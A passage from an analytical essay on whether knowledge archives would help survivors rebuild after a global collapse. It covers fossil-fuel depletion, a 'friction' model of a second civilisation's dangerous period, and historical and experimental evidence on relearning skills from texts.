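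The formula also leaves out speed. Ord's *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well humanity is doing over time. It counts advancements and speed-ups as separate ways of changing that value. But gaining a century would matter little to a civilisation that lasted for millions of years.

Finally, *v*₁ can be higher than *v*₀. Ezell and colleagues want their archive to work like an aircraft's black box, recording wars, neglected risks and the events that led to the disaster. They expect people who inherit such a record to take catastrophic risks more seriously than we do and to be more careful about which technologies they develop first. Ezell and colleagues do not test this, but even a small effect could matter. If a store raised the chance of recovery only from 0.90 to 0.91 but made the recovered civilisation 3% better, it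 would add about 3.7 on the scale of 100, of which about 2.7 would come from improving recoveries that would have happened without it.

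## Would a second civilisation have a harder climb?

The value of a recovered civilisation depends on the character of the people who rebuild it, and may also depend on the resources left to them. An earlier industrial society would already have mined and drilled the planet. If this made industry harder to regain, it would lower *p*₀, the chance that survivors recover without a store. If it also kept a recovered civilisation in danger for longer, it would lower *v*₀, and each recovery that a store added would be worth less.

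### What people have used up

Mining and drilling companies usually take the cheapest deposits first. In 1859 drillers in Pennsylvania struck oil about 21 metres down, but many wells today are several kilometres deep, and some start from the sea floor. Dartnell (2015) points out in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* that people have already consumed the most easily drained crude oil. Survivors with simple tools could not reach most of the rest.

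Burning coal and oil uses them up, whereas metals and phosphorus remain on Earth in some form. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025), a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, describes the problem with metals and phosphorus as one of entropy. The atoms end up so thinly spread that collecting them is harder than digging up the original ore was. For example, farmers put phosphorus on their fields, and much of it washes into the sea. In the earlier *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Arepo guesses that phosphorus reserves would run out around the second or third time people rebuilt.

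Survivors might have easier access to metal than the first industrialists did, because ruined cities would be full of refined steel, copper and aluminium. It is unclear how long this metal would remain usable. Arepo, citing Alan Weisman's book *The World Without Us*, suggests that much of it would corrode into scattered particles within perhaps 500 years. But in the passage Arepo quotes, aluminium dishwasher parts and stainless steel pans are still solid after 500 years in a temperate forest. Ordinary steel rusts much faster, so 500 years may be too long an estimate for it and too short for more resistant metals.

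Recycling also loses metal. Arepo assumes that people melt down their scrap every ten years and lose 5% of it each time. After 13 rounds, or 130 years, about 51% (0.95¹³) would be left. However, a rail or girder can stay in use much longer than ten years. If people melted down the average piece every 30 years, about half the metal would still be left after 400 years.

### Industry without coal

The only industrial revolution that arose independently ran on coal. *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022), an essay on a history blog, allows that other fuels and technologies might have worked, but its author has never seen a plausible alternative that did not just move the same technologies and systems somewhere else.

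Coal was especially useful when steam engines were new and inefficient. The first practical ones wasted nearly all the energy in their fuel, but they pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Engineers then had decades to improve them. Dartnell doubts that people without easily mined coal would ever get to test such wasteful prototypes. They might have to build an internal combustion engine without first learning from the simpler steam engine.

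Survivors could generate electricity from wind and falling water, but producing enough heat would be harder. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes Dartnell as saying that smelting metal, making glass and producing artificial fertiliser all require a lot of heat, most of which now comes from fossil fuels. Survivors would probably still have to burn something, because Dartnell thinks it would be difficult to reach the temperature of a blast furnace by concentrating sunlight with mirrors, and that method depends on the local climate.

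Charcoal could replace fossil fuels in ironmaking. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, a commentary on Dartnell's essay, cites Brazil, where ironworks still use charcoal in their furnaces. Dartnell's answer to whether people could industrialise without fossil fuels is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". The best chance would be to burn wood for heat and use renewable sources for electricity, which would work only for a fairly small population. Dartnell suggests places such as Scandinavia or Canada, which have both forests and fast rivers.

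A rough calculation shows why the size of the population matters. Suppose a hectare of managed woodland yields five tonnes of dry wood a year, containing about 90 gigajoules of energy. Between 1800 and 1850 the world used about 0.9 exajoules of fossil energy a year (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules). Replacing that with wood would take about 100,000 square kilometres of woodland, roughly the area of Iceland, or two to three times as much if people first turned the wood into charcoal. Replacing the roughly 500 exajoules a year that the world now gets from fossil fuels would take about 56 million square kilometres, more than the area of all the forest on Earth. Wood could therefore fuel an early industrial revolution, but not an economy close to the size of today's.

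Advanced Science News' *Would a fossil fuel free industrial revolution have been possible* is more optimistic. Its view is that human ingenuity would have found another route in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries if people had had no fossil fuels and had not burned down the forests instead. Perhaps it would have, but this is a hope about what inventors would do, and no society has industrialised this way.

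A shortage of coal makes recovery less likely, but it could also make a knowledge store more useful. With plentiful coal, survivors could start with a crude engine and improve it by trial and error. Without it, they would need an efficient engine almost from the start, and a store could contain the design. Long Now quotes Dartnell's point that the plan to run industry on wood and renewables assumes people can build efficient steam turbines and combustion engines, when they might have lost the knowledge to do so. Instructions for managing woodland, making charcoal and building water turbines would help them more than a manual that retraced the British industrial revolution.

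### Leaving coal in the ground

MacAskill would prefer to leave coal unburned. In the endnotes to his book, as Arepo quotes them, he puts the chance of recovering from a catastrophe at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and at below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. By these figures, using up those fuels would more than double the chance of failing to recover, from at most 5% to more than 10%. It would lower the chance of recovery by more than five percentage points, whereas the store in the earlier example raised it by one.

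Plenty of accessible coal remains. According to What We Owe The Future, surface-minable coal reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than the roughly 7,400 exajoules the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Survivors with all of that coal could in principle match that energy use. The book gives no later worldwide figure, but the world has since burned roughly 160 exajoules of coal a year from surface and underground mines combined, so people can have used at most about a third of the 2010 surface reserve.

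Early industry needs far less. The coal in a single mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, contains about 24 exajoules, more than half of the 44 that the world used between 1800 and 1850. But survivors would have to live near such a deposit or be able to transport the coal.

How much surface coal will be left if a collapse comes in a century is hard to predict. Solar power has become very cheap, but people burn more coal than ever, according to the London Review of Books' *More and More and More*. MacAskill points out that fossil fuels are difficult to replace for some uses, such as high-temperature heat for steel and cement. The activities that are hardest to run without fossil fuels cause about 27% of emissions. If nobody finds cheap substitutes for these fuels, people may keep mining surface coal long after they stop burning it for electricity.

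MacAskill has proposed that philanthropists buy a coal mine and close it, an idea that was also on the Future Fund's list. *Should we buy coal mines?* draws on about 50 hours of work and on conversations with more than ten experts. It concentrates on the United States and Australia because the legal and political barriers seemed lower there. Even where the purchase is legal, closing one mine raises the price of coal slightly and encourages other owners to dig more. The coal also stays in the ground only if every later owner leaves it there. But the purchase has one clear advantage over an archive, because any reduction in coal burning also limits climate change, whether or not a collapse happens.

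### A second time of perils

Most writers on recovery stop at the return of industry, but Arepo considers what follows. A recovered civilisation would eventually develop nuclear weapons or something equally dangerous, and then have to survive its own time of perils. Arepo defines success as getting through that period and settling other star systems securely enough that no single disaster could end civilisation.

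Let *r* be the chance each year that a civilisation brings about its own collapse, and *N* the number of years it needs to get from its first dangerous technology to safety. To succeed, it has to survive every one of those years, so

chance of success = (1 − *r*)^*N*.

Arepo expects each civilisation to take longer than the one before, because earlier ones have used the best resources. "Friction", *F*, is the factor by which the number of years, *N*, grows after each collapse. A second civilisation's chance is then (1 − *r*)^(*F* × *N*), a third's is (1 − *r*)^(*F*² × *N*), and so on.

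In one of Arepo's cases, the risk is 0.3% a year and the time of perils lasts 155 years. The risk is roughly the sum of the higher published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The period starts in 1945, when the first nuclear bombs exploded, and ends in 2100, because users of the forecasting site Metaculus thought there was about an even chance of a self-sustaining colony on Mars by then. We have already survived 80 of the 155 years.

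| Civilisation | Dangerous years to survive | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ours, from now on | 75 | 80% |
| Second, no friction | 155 | 63% |
| Second, friction of 1.4 | 219 | 52% |
| Second, friction of 2 | 310 | 39% |
| Second, friction of 4 | 620 | 16% |
| Second, friction of 16 | 2,480 | under 0.1% |

With fourfold friction, the chance falls from 80% to 16%. Seventeen points of that fall come from having to start the time of perils again when we are already halfway through ours, not from resources. Friction accounts for the other 47 points, and halving it would raise the chance to 39%.

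The results depend heavily on the annual risk. At 0.1% a year and with friction of four, a second civilisation would still have a 54% chance, compared with 93% for ours. At 1.6% a year, which Arepo derives from Cold War close calls, ours would have a 30% chance and the second almost none.

These figures change the earlier comparison between a treaty that lowered the chance of collapse from 10% to 9% and a store that lowered the chance of never recovering from 20% to 18%. The two do equal good for the long-term future only if a recovered civilisation would be worth as much as ours. If its chance of success is 16%, compared with 80% for ours, it is worth only a fifth as much. A collapse would then destroy an average of 84% of the future's value, because the 80% of collapses that end in recovery would each preserve only a fifth of it. The treaty would save 0.84% of that value (1% × 84%) and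 the store 0.04% (10% × 2% × one fifth), so the treaty would do 21 times as much good.

### Which years are worth saving?

In this model, regaining industry sooner doesn't make a civilisation more likely to last, because the formula has no term for the centuries before dangerous technology returns. If a knowledge store helped survivors regain industry 100 years sooner, the time of perils would still last 620 years and their descendants' chance of success would still be 16%. If the store instead shortened the time of perils by 100 years, the chance would rise to about 21%.

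Scrap metal rusts, so people who recovered within a century or two would have more of it to reuse and might face less difficulty later. But *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that people who took more than 10,000 years to rebuild could be better placed than people who took 500, because forests would have grown back and the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air. It also argues that if resources are what limits later civilisations, passing on more of them may do more good than speeding up recovery.

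Under the formula, a knowledge store is more valuable if it holds information that would be useful late in redevelopment. A library that ended with the steam engine would stop helping long before the dangerous years began. When a reader questioned the essay, Arepo replied that one might expect friction to increase mainly when a society ran out of technical information from earlier civilisations. Until then, its engineers could copy things they knew had worked. Instructions for efficient solar cells or safe reactors might therefore save years within the time of perils, though the reactor instructions could also help people make weapons.

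Information about risk could matter as much as information about energy. With a friction of four, lowering the annual risk from 0.3% to 0.2% would raise the chance of success from 16% to 29%. Ezell and colleagues hope their record of past disasters would have this kind of effect.

### How good a guess is friction?

Arepo's friction values are illustrative, and Arepo says friction is extremely hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. The values are loosely based on how much energy people get back for each unit they use to obtain it. Friction of 1.4 describes a world where future engineers get much better returns from renewables, or where wreckage helps a lot. Friction of four describes a world where a few fossil deposits remain and nuclear power contributes a respectable amount. Friction of 16 could describe a world where most energy has to come from solar power that is no more efficient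 than it is now.

A fourfold rise in the effort needed to get energy need not mean a fourfold delay. Suppose that a society spends a tenth of its effort on getting energy, and that the same amount of energy then takes four times as much effort to get. The society's total output would take 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times as much effort as before. If progress slowed in proportion, friction would be 1.3 and the second civilisation's chance about 55%. This is too optimistic if the extra effort rules out some industries altogether.

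Michael Dickens objected to the essay's central image, in which a civilisation lives off a very tall apple tree and has already eaten the lower apples. Dickens thought the parable was about the chance of recovery, because low apples help people who have only short ladders, and their descendants will be fine once they have rebuilt the tall ones. Arepo called this a good point. A lack of surface coal, for example, should matter most to people who cannot yet build deep mines or solar panels. By the time they can build nuclear weapons, they will have other sources of energy, so much of the delay may come before then, in years the formula leaves out. The objection is less persuasive for phosphorus and scarce metals, which an advanced economy would still need.

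Arepo also keeps the annual risk the same for every civilisation. One reader suggested that a society with few resources would have to live more sustainably and might be less prone to collapse. There is also reason to expect a higher risk, because a collapse is evidence that this level of technology is dangerous. What We Owe The Future gives an example. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 90% probability that a civilisation like ours has a 1% chance of collapsing within a century, and a 10% probability that the chance is 40%. Their overall probability of a collapse is about 5%. If a collapse happens, they should become 82% confident in the 40% figure and put the probability of a second collapse at about 33%. The estimate rises even if the survivors manage risk as well as we do, because the first collapse is evidence that the risk was high all along.

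### Would scrap give them a head start?

Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that later civilisations might have it as easy as we did, or easier, because we have left so many refined materials lying around. Arepo accepts that this would help but thinks the effect is small, for three reasons:

- scrap is a windfall, and over several collapses it cannot make up for resources that keep getting harder to reach;
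- the boost is probably smaller than the uncertainty about everything else in the model;
- most of the windfall would disappear if the gap between civilisations lasted more than a few centuries.

Scrap could also be hard to collect. A mine produces a great deal of ore in one place, so its owners can build a railway to it, but survivors might have to search hundreds of miles of ruins for scrap.

The argument about several collapses is sound, but it does little to show that the second civilisation would struggle. That civilisation would have our scrap, and it is also the one that a store built today is most likely to reach. In Rodriguez's estimate of recovery times, leftover materials and depleted resources together changed the speed of progress by a factor of between 0.5 and 1.5. If the same range applied to the time of perils, friction would lie between 2 and about 0.7, and the second civilisation's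 chance of success between 39% and 73%. Friction as high as four is therefore doubtful if survivors would rebuild within a few centuries. The low chances of success are more plausible after a dark age of a thousand years or more.

### If the danger never passes

Resources matter as much as Arepo thinks only if a safe future follows the time of perils. Thorstad doubts that one will, and he shows in *High risk, low reward* that surviving any one catastrophe is less valuable if risk is high and never falls.

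In the simple model from earlier, with value *v* and risk *r* in every century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*. If people survive, this century and later ones have a total expected value of *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives a gain of *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of civilisation, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter.

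The result changes if the risk eventually drops. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and later falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and about 0.1 if it lasts 50. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be wiser to make their remaining time as happy as possible.

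Friction can make the dangerous period much longer. In the earlier example, a recovered civilisation had five dangerous centuries ahead of it. Fourfold friction would extend that to 20 centuries. The civilisation's future would then be worth about 15 centuries instead of 330, and a store that raised the chance of recovery by ten percentage points would be worth about 1.5 centuries instead of 33.

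If the risk never falls, friction doesn't matter. At a constant 20% per century, our future is worth four centuries, and so is the future of a civilisation that has just recovered, however slowly its technology improves. Preventing a collapse then loses its 21-fold advantage, and the store and the treaty are again equally good for the long-term future, though much less is at stake in either case.

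Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner one of the best reasons to expect the risk to fall. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a larger share of their income on safety. If that is right, a second civilisation with poorer resources would probably become safe later than we would. Thorstad replies that danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas people who think the risk is high mostly worry about new technology, such as engineered pathogens. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it. The risk may still fall, but these objections make it unwise to assume that it will fall soon.

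### Ten simulated futures

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, instead simulated repeated collapses. They mainly wanted to know how often a distant civilisation would be active enough for astronomers to detect it. They took ten scenarios for Earth's future from earlier work and ran each one 200 times over 1,000 years. The scenarios range from an egalitarian golden age to an authoritarian state short of resources.

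A simulated civilisation starts with a stock of resources and a level of technology. Every year its technology improves by a fixed amount and its stock shrinks by a fixed amount. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random hazard strikes. It then keeps only a fraction of its technology and is dormant for some decades before starting again with a fraction of its original stock, which Blanco and colleagues call the recovery fraction.

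Civilisations in the ten scenarios were active 38% to 100% of the time. In seven scenarios, every run included a collapse. When Blanco and colleagues varied one number at a time in those seven, the recovery fraction and how fast people used up resources usually mattered most. The exception was a high-tech scenario in which random hazards caused most collapses.

They chose the numbers to fit the stories and did not measure them. The 38% comes from "Living with the Land", a scenario they describe as a low-impact society, although it uses up its stock faster than any of the others. After its first collapse, it has enough for only 24 years of activity between dormant periods of about a century. The result follows almost entirely from the numbers they chose.

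Blanco and colleagues recommend "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge for rebuilding, as a way to raise the recovery fraction. But in their model the recovery fraction restores only resources. A separate number sets how much technology survives a collapse, and they left it out of the detailed comparison because its effect was negligible. Technology in the model never influences how fast a civilisation uses resources, when it collapses or how long it stays dormant, so survivors who lost all their knowledge would be active for just as many years. The simulation therefore does not test whether a knowledge store would help.

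The "Ouroboros" scenario starts with 800 units of resources, uses 1.3 a year and has no random hazards, so its collapse dates can be worked out by hand. The stock lasts 800 / 1.3 years, which puts the first collapse near year 615. After 70 dormant years, people start again with 35% of the original stock, or 280 units. These last 215 years, and the second collapse comes near year 901. With a recovery fraction of 0.60 instead of 0.35, people would restart with 480 units, enough for 369 years, and the second collapse would come around year 1054, after the simulation has ended.

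| Recovery fraction | Dormant years after a collapse | Collapses within 1,000 years | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 70 | years 615 and 901 | 86% |
| 0.60 | 70 | year 615 | 93% |
| 0.35 | 35 | years 615 and 866 | 93% |

The 86% is close to the 87% that Blanco and colleagues report as the average of their runs. They also write that a recovery fraction of 0.60 delays the first collapse, but by their own equations it delays the second, because the recovery fraction has no effect until a collapse has happened.

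A knowledge store would fit better in the table's other column, the length of the dormant period. Blanco and colleagues suggest that survivors might need a long time to work out what the kits meant, because knowing that something works is different from knowing how to do it. They also suggest that clearer communication could shorten the delay. Halving the dormant period to 35 years would raise the active share to 93%, as much as the larger stock of resources would. It would also bring the second collapse forward by 35 years, because people would start using up their smaller stock sooner.

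## Does surviving written knowledge restore lost skills?

A knowledge store helps survivors only if they can relearn skills from its instructions. The earlier calculation used an invented figure of 50% for the chance that people who found a store would understand it. Better evidence comes from old texts that survived after the skills they described were lost, and from experiments on how people pass skills on.

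### Greek mathematics and medicine

Euclid wrote the *Elements*, the standard Greek textbook of geometry, around 300 BC. The Roman scholar Boethius translated at least part of it into Latin around AD 500, but most of the translation was lost, leaving Latin readers mainly with definitions and theorems without proofs. Around 1025 two schoolmasters, Ragimbold of Cologne and Radolf of Liège, exchanged letters about a remark in Boethius that the interior angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but neither could work out what an interior angle was.

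Outside western Europe, people had never stopped using the complete text. Byzantine scribes kept copying it in Greek. From the late eighth century, caliphs and rich families in Baghdad paid scholars to translate Greek science into Arabic, and the *Elements* was among the earlier books they chose. Many of the translators worked in the fields they translated. Thabit ibn Qurra, who revised a later Arabic version of Euclid, was a leading mathematician. Hunayn ibn Ishaq, who died in 873, was a physician who listed 129 works by the Greek doctor Galen and noted who had translated them. He compared several manuscripts of a work when he could get them. He searched for one of Galen's books in Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt, and found only about half of it, in Damascus.

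Latin readers got much of this material back from Arabic. Constantine the African translated medical books at the abbey of Monte Cassino in the late eleventh century, and Adelard of Bath translated the *Elements* around 1120. Gerard of Cremona went to Toledo to find Ptolemy's *Almagest*, the main Greek work on astronomy. He learned Arabic there and translated about 70 books. Teachers at the new universities then lectured on the translations, which also brought back Galen's mistakes about anatomy.

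About 600 years therefore passed in Western Europe between Boethius's translation of Euclid and Adelard's. Western scholars then learned, in places such as Toledo, from a civilisation whose mathematicians and doctors had been using and improving the Greek texts for three centuries. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such civilisation to learn from, so their position would be closer to that of Ragimbold and Radolf. However, a modern textbook with diagrams and worked examples would have quickly answered the two men's question.

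### Roman concrete

The architect Vitruvius described concrete in a Latin treatise of about 25 BC. For harbours, he recommended mixing one part lime with two parts of a volcanic powder from the Bay of Naples, which produces a concrete that sets under water. Scribes kept copying the treatise, and the oldest surviving manuscript dates from about 800. But builders in much of Europe stopped making concrete on the Roman scale after the western empire fell. Engineers did not understand what makes lime set under water until John Smeaton experimented with it in 1756, before building the Eddystone lighthouse off Plymouth.

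For more than 900 years, Europeans had a copy of Vitruvius's instructions for making concrete but made little use of them. One reason is that the instructions relied on a local material, volcanic powder, which a mason in northern France did not have. Vitruvius did not know the chemistry, so he could not suggest a substitute. Smeaton later found that limestone containing clay makes lime that sets under water, so builders could look for suitable stone nearby.

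The text may also describe the method wrongly. Vitruvius tells builders to soak the lime before mixing it. Linda Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Hot mixing*, examined lumps of lime in a Roman city wall and concluded that the builders had mixed in dry quicklime, which heats violently on contact with water. They think this helped the concrete seal its own cracks. If so, a reader who followed Vitruvius would have made weaker concrete than the Romans did.

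However, medieval builders could manage without concrete. They built cathedrals in cut stone with lime mortar, and few rulers could have paid for a Roman harbour. Monks did most of the copying of Vitruvius, and most of the people who mixed mortar could not read Latin. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from poor instructions and how much from a lack of builders who wanted to follow them.

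### How many copies are enough?

Readers can learn nothing from a book if every copy has gone. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, estimated how much medieval fiction about knights and heroes has disappeared, using a method that ecologists developed to count species they have not seen. Each story is treated as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. If many stories survive in only one manuscript and few in two, there are probably many more that survive in none. The estimate is

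lost works ≥ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *f*₁ is the number of works that survive in one manuscript and *f*₂ the number that survive in two. Across six languages, *f*₁ was 326 and *f*₂ was 143, which gives about 372 lost works. Since 799 survive, there were originally about 1,170, and 68% of them are left. An extension of the method suggests that people once made about 40,600 manuscripts, of which 3,648 remain, or 9%.

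| Language | Works that survive | Manuscripts that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| German | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| French | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Dutch | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| All six | 68.3% | 9.0% |

If each manuscript had an independent 9% chance of surviving, a work would need 25 copies for a 90% chance that at least one would survive, and 49 copies for a 99% chance. The earlier example assumed a 10% chance for each of twenty sets of books, which gave an 88% chance that at least one would survive. Using 9% instead gives 85%, so the assumption was reasonable for about five to ten centuries.

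The manuscripts average about 35 per work. If scribes had made exactly 35 copies of each, about 96% of the works should have survived. Far fewer did, largely because scribes made many copies of a few favourites and very few of the rest. Kestemont and colleagues likewise stress that French literature was large but included many rarely copied works, whereas Irish and Icelandic scribes spread their copies more evenly.

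Ordinary libraries might not preserve enough. Rodriguez's 800 surviving libraries might hold hundreds of copies of the same novels and no guide to building a furnace. Designers of a knowledge store can avoid this by including the same number of copies of every essential book.

The survival rates also overstate the chance that a technical manual would survive in usable form. The method gives only a minimum for the number of lost works, and it counts a work as surviving even if only a scrap remains. Some scraps survive because bookbinders used old parchment to stiffen spines, and pieces of one Norse manuscript were used to line a bishop's mitre. A historian can identify a romance from a strip of parchment too small to hold usable instructions for building a pump.

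### What written accounts leave out

Even a complete and recent text may not be enough to restore a lost skill. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and he later interviewed people at five laboratories in North America. The laser was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

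Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and plenty of papers were available. Laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by hiring someone who had worked there. Even a visit often wasn't enough, and people had to go back with more questions.

The readers missed that one wire had to be short. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made its lead to the top electrode too long, and the lead's inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

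The builders could not have written everything down, because they did not fully understand the laser. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another laboratory's instructions gave equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the shape impossible to make, but two others built working lasers, one by filing the shape roughly from templates and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

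Some of the difficulty came from secrecy, which would not affect a knowledge store. Scientists wrote the early papers to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The laboratory that decided to follow it still began by phoning its authors, and changed its electrode material as a result. Collins also accepts that someone could have reinvented the laser without reading anything.

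The study combines two kinds of tacit knowledge that a store's builders should separate. The first can be written down once somebody has noticed that it matters, such as "Keep this wire short". Judging by eye when hot steel is ready for quenching is the second kind, which takes practice however good the description. Builders can find many omissions of the first kind by giving a manual to novices and watching where they fail, but only while experts are still around to explain the failures.

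Such gaps can last a long time even among professionals. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses, and attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Booklets and teachers

Survivors would start with much simpler things than lasers. In *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017) tested how much a teacher adds when people learn to tie knots. They gave 115 students up to 30 minutes to tie one of four knots. Everyone had a finished knot and a picture of it. Some also had a booklet of step-by-step pictures, and others had the booklet and a fellow student who had already mastered the knot. Raters who did not know how a student had learned scored each attempt from 1 (nothing right)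 to 5 (complete and correct).

| Knot | Finished knot and picture | With a booklet | With a booklet and a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Bend | 4.78 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Improved Clinch | 5.00 | 4.85 | 4.80 |
| Trucker's Hitch | 3.33 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| Purcell Prusik Loop | 2.67 | 2.00 | 4.60 |

Students could tie the two easy knots just by looking at a finished one. On the difficult knots, a teacher improved scores substantially, but the booklet made no significant difference. A teacher raised the average score on the hardest knot from 2.00 to 4.60, and the booklet gave no advantage there.

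The booklets contained no words and showed no hands, so a good written manual might work better. The researchers also didn't record what the teachers did, so it is unclear why they helped so much.

The teachers' own training is more encouraging for a store. Before the test, they had mastered their knots from the same booklets, though they could ask the experimenter for help. In each class of 13 to 17 students, the researchers needed only one person per knot to succeed, and that person could then teach somebody else. Likewise, a store does not have to be clear to every survivor, because if one reader in twenty can make a tool from the instructions, that reader can teach the other nineteen.

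Industry needs many skills at once, however. If a water turbine required 20 skills and a team had a 90% chance of getting each one right from a book, it would get all 20 right on the first attempt only 12% of the time. At 98% per skill, it would do so 67% of the time. Teams could try again after a failure if they had materials and food to spare.

### Can a small population keep its skills?

A relearned skill also has to last. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model in which skills can fade if too few people are learning them. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Somebody in a large group is likely to equal or surpass the person they copied, but in a small group even the best learner may fall short.

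Let *N* be the number of learners, α the amount by which a typical copy falls short, and β the spread of learners' results. The change in average skill per generation is then

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill grows if the number of learners, *N*, is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if it is below. The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy. To keep the skill, a population needs about 620 learners if the ratio is 7, 1,670 if it is 8 and 4,550 if it is 9. A good manual should make copying more accurate. If it lowered the ratio from 8 to 7, the number of learners needed would fall from about 1,670 to 620. Later generations could also go back to the manual, whereas people in the model can learn only from the generation before.

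Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, or about 800 learners of any one craft, excluding children, older people and one sex. Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, whereas Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 about 3,000 years later, and none after that. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians also lost warm clothing and fishing gear. He doubts that the climate explains these losses, because people in colder Tierra del Fuego had bows, nets and sewn clothes.

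Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the history. Bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians still made baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and some stone tools, all of which are harder to make. A theory in which people lose their most difficult skills does not fit this record well.

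Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies often learn from their parents rather than seeking out the best practitioner. Henrich had shown that mixing the two kinds of learning slows the change in skill but does not change the threshold. But the result depends on some people copying the best. If everyone copies only their parents, or copies whatever most people do, Vaesen and colleagues find no link between population and skill. They add that a population can make up for losing gifted people by practising more.

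Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes, such as a risky environment. Six found no effect of population size. The other two, one of 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania and one of 45 small food-producing societies, did find an effect. They suspect this is because larger societies have more specialists. That explanation would lead to much the same advice for survivors of a collapse, since a village of 300 can't support a full-time glassmaker whichever theory is right.

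The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence that isolation destroys skills, and a poor model of the danger after a collapse. Bone tools dwindled over thousands of years, whereas survivors could lose the ability to make bearings when the last machinist died. Eighty million people are far more than Henrich's threshold requires, but if they lost touch with each other, they would make up 20,000 separate populations of Tasmania's size. Survivors' ability to travel and trade may matter more than their number.

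### Larger groups in the laboratory

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one of the best-known experiments to control who learns from whom, which Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2013. They put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. Over 15 rounds, players could make either a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net, and could copy others in their group. Larger groups were less likely to let the designs deteriorate, improved them more often, and more often preserved both.

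Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. In their reply, Derex, Beugin and colleagues argued that one cannot infer how individuals behave from how groups do, and that the right level of analysis depends on the question. A larger group can do better even when its members are no better individually. If each person independently has a 30% chance of remembering how to make a net, the chance that at least one person remembers is 51% in a group of two and 99.7% in a group of 16. Preserving a skill depends on the group's chance, as long as whoever remembers can teach the others.

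Muthukrishna and colleagues compared chains in which each newcomer learned from one predecessor with chains in which five newcomers could learn from five predecessors. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that people with five predecessors to learn from did markedly better on hard tasks such as tying complex knots.

Having more examples to learn from does not always help. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students make paper planes. Some worked alone, making eight planes in a row. The others formed chains of eight generations and saw one, two or four planes from the generation before. From the first plane or generation to the last, flight distance rose by 1.38 metres for people working alone and by 1.21 metres for people who saw one plane. It rose by only 0.22 metres for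 those who saw two, and fell by 0.23 metres for those who saw four.

The larger groups had started with better planes to copy. But people in this experiment had to look at every plane, including the bad ones, whereas people in the earlier experiments could pick out the most successful design and ignore the rest. Fay and colleagues found that people copied less accurately the more planes they saw. They tentatively suggest that looking at several planes overloaded working memory.

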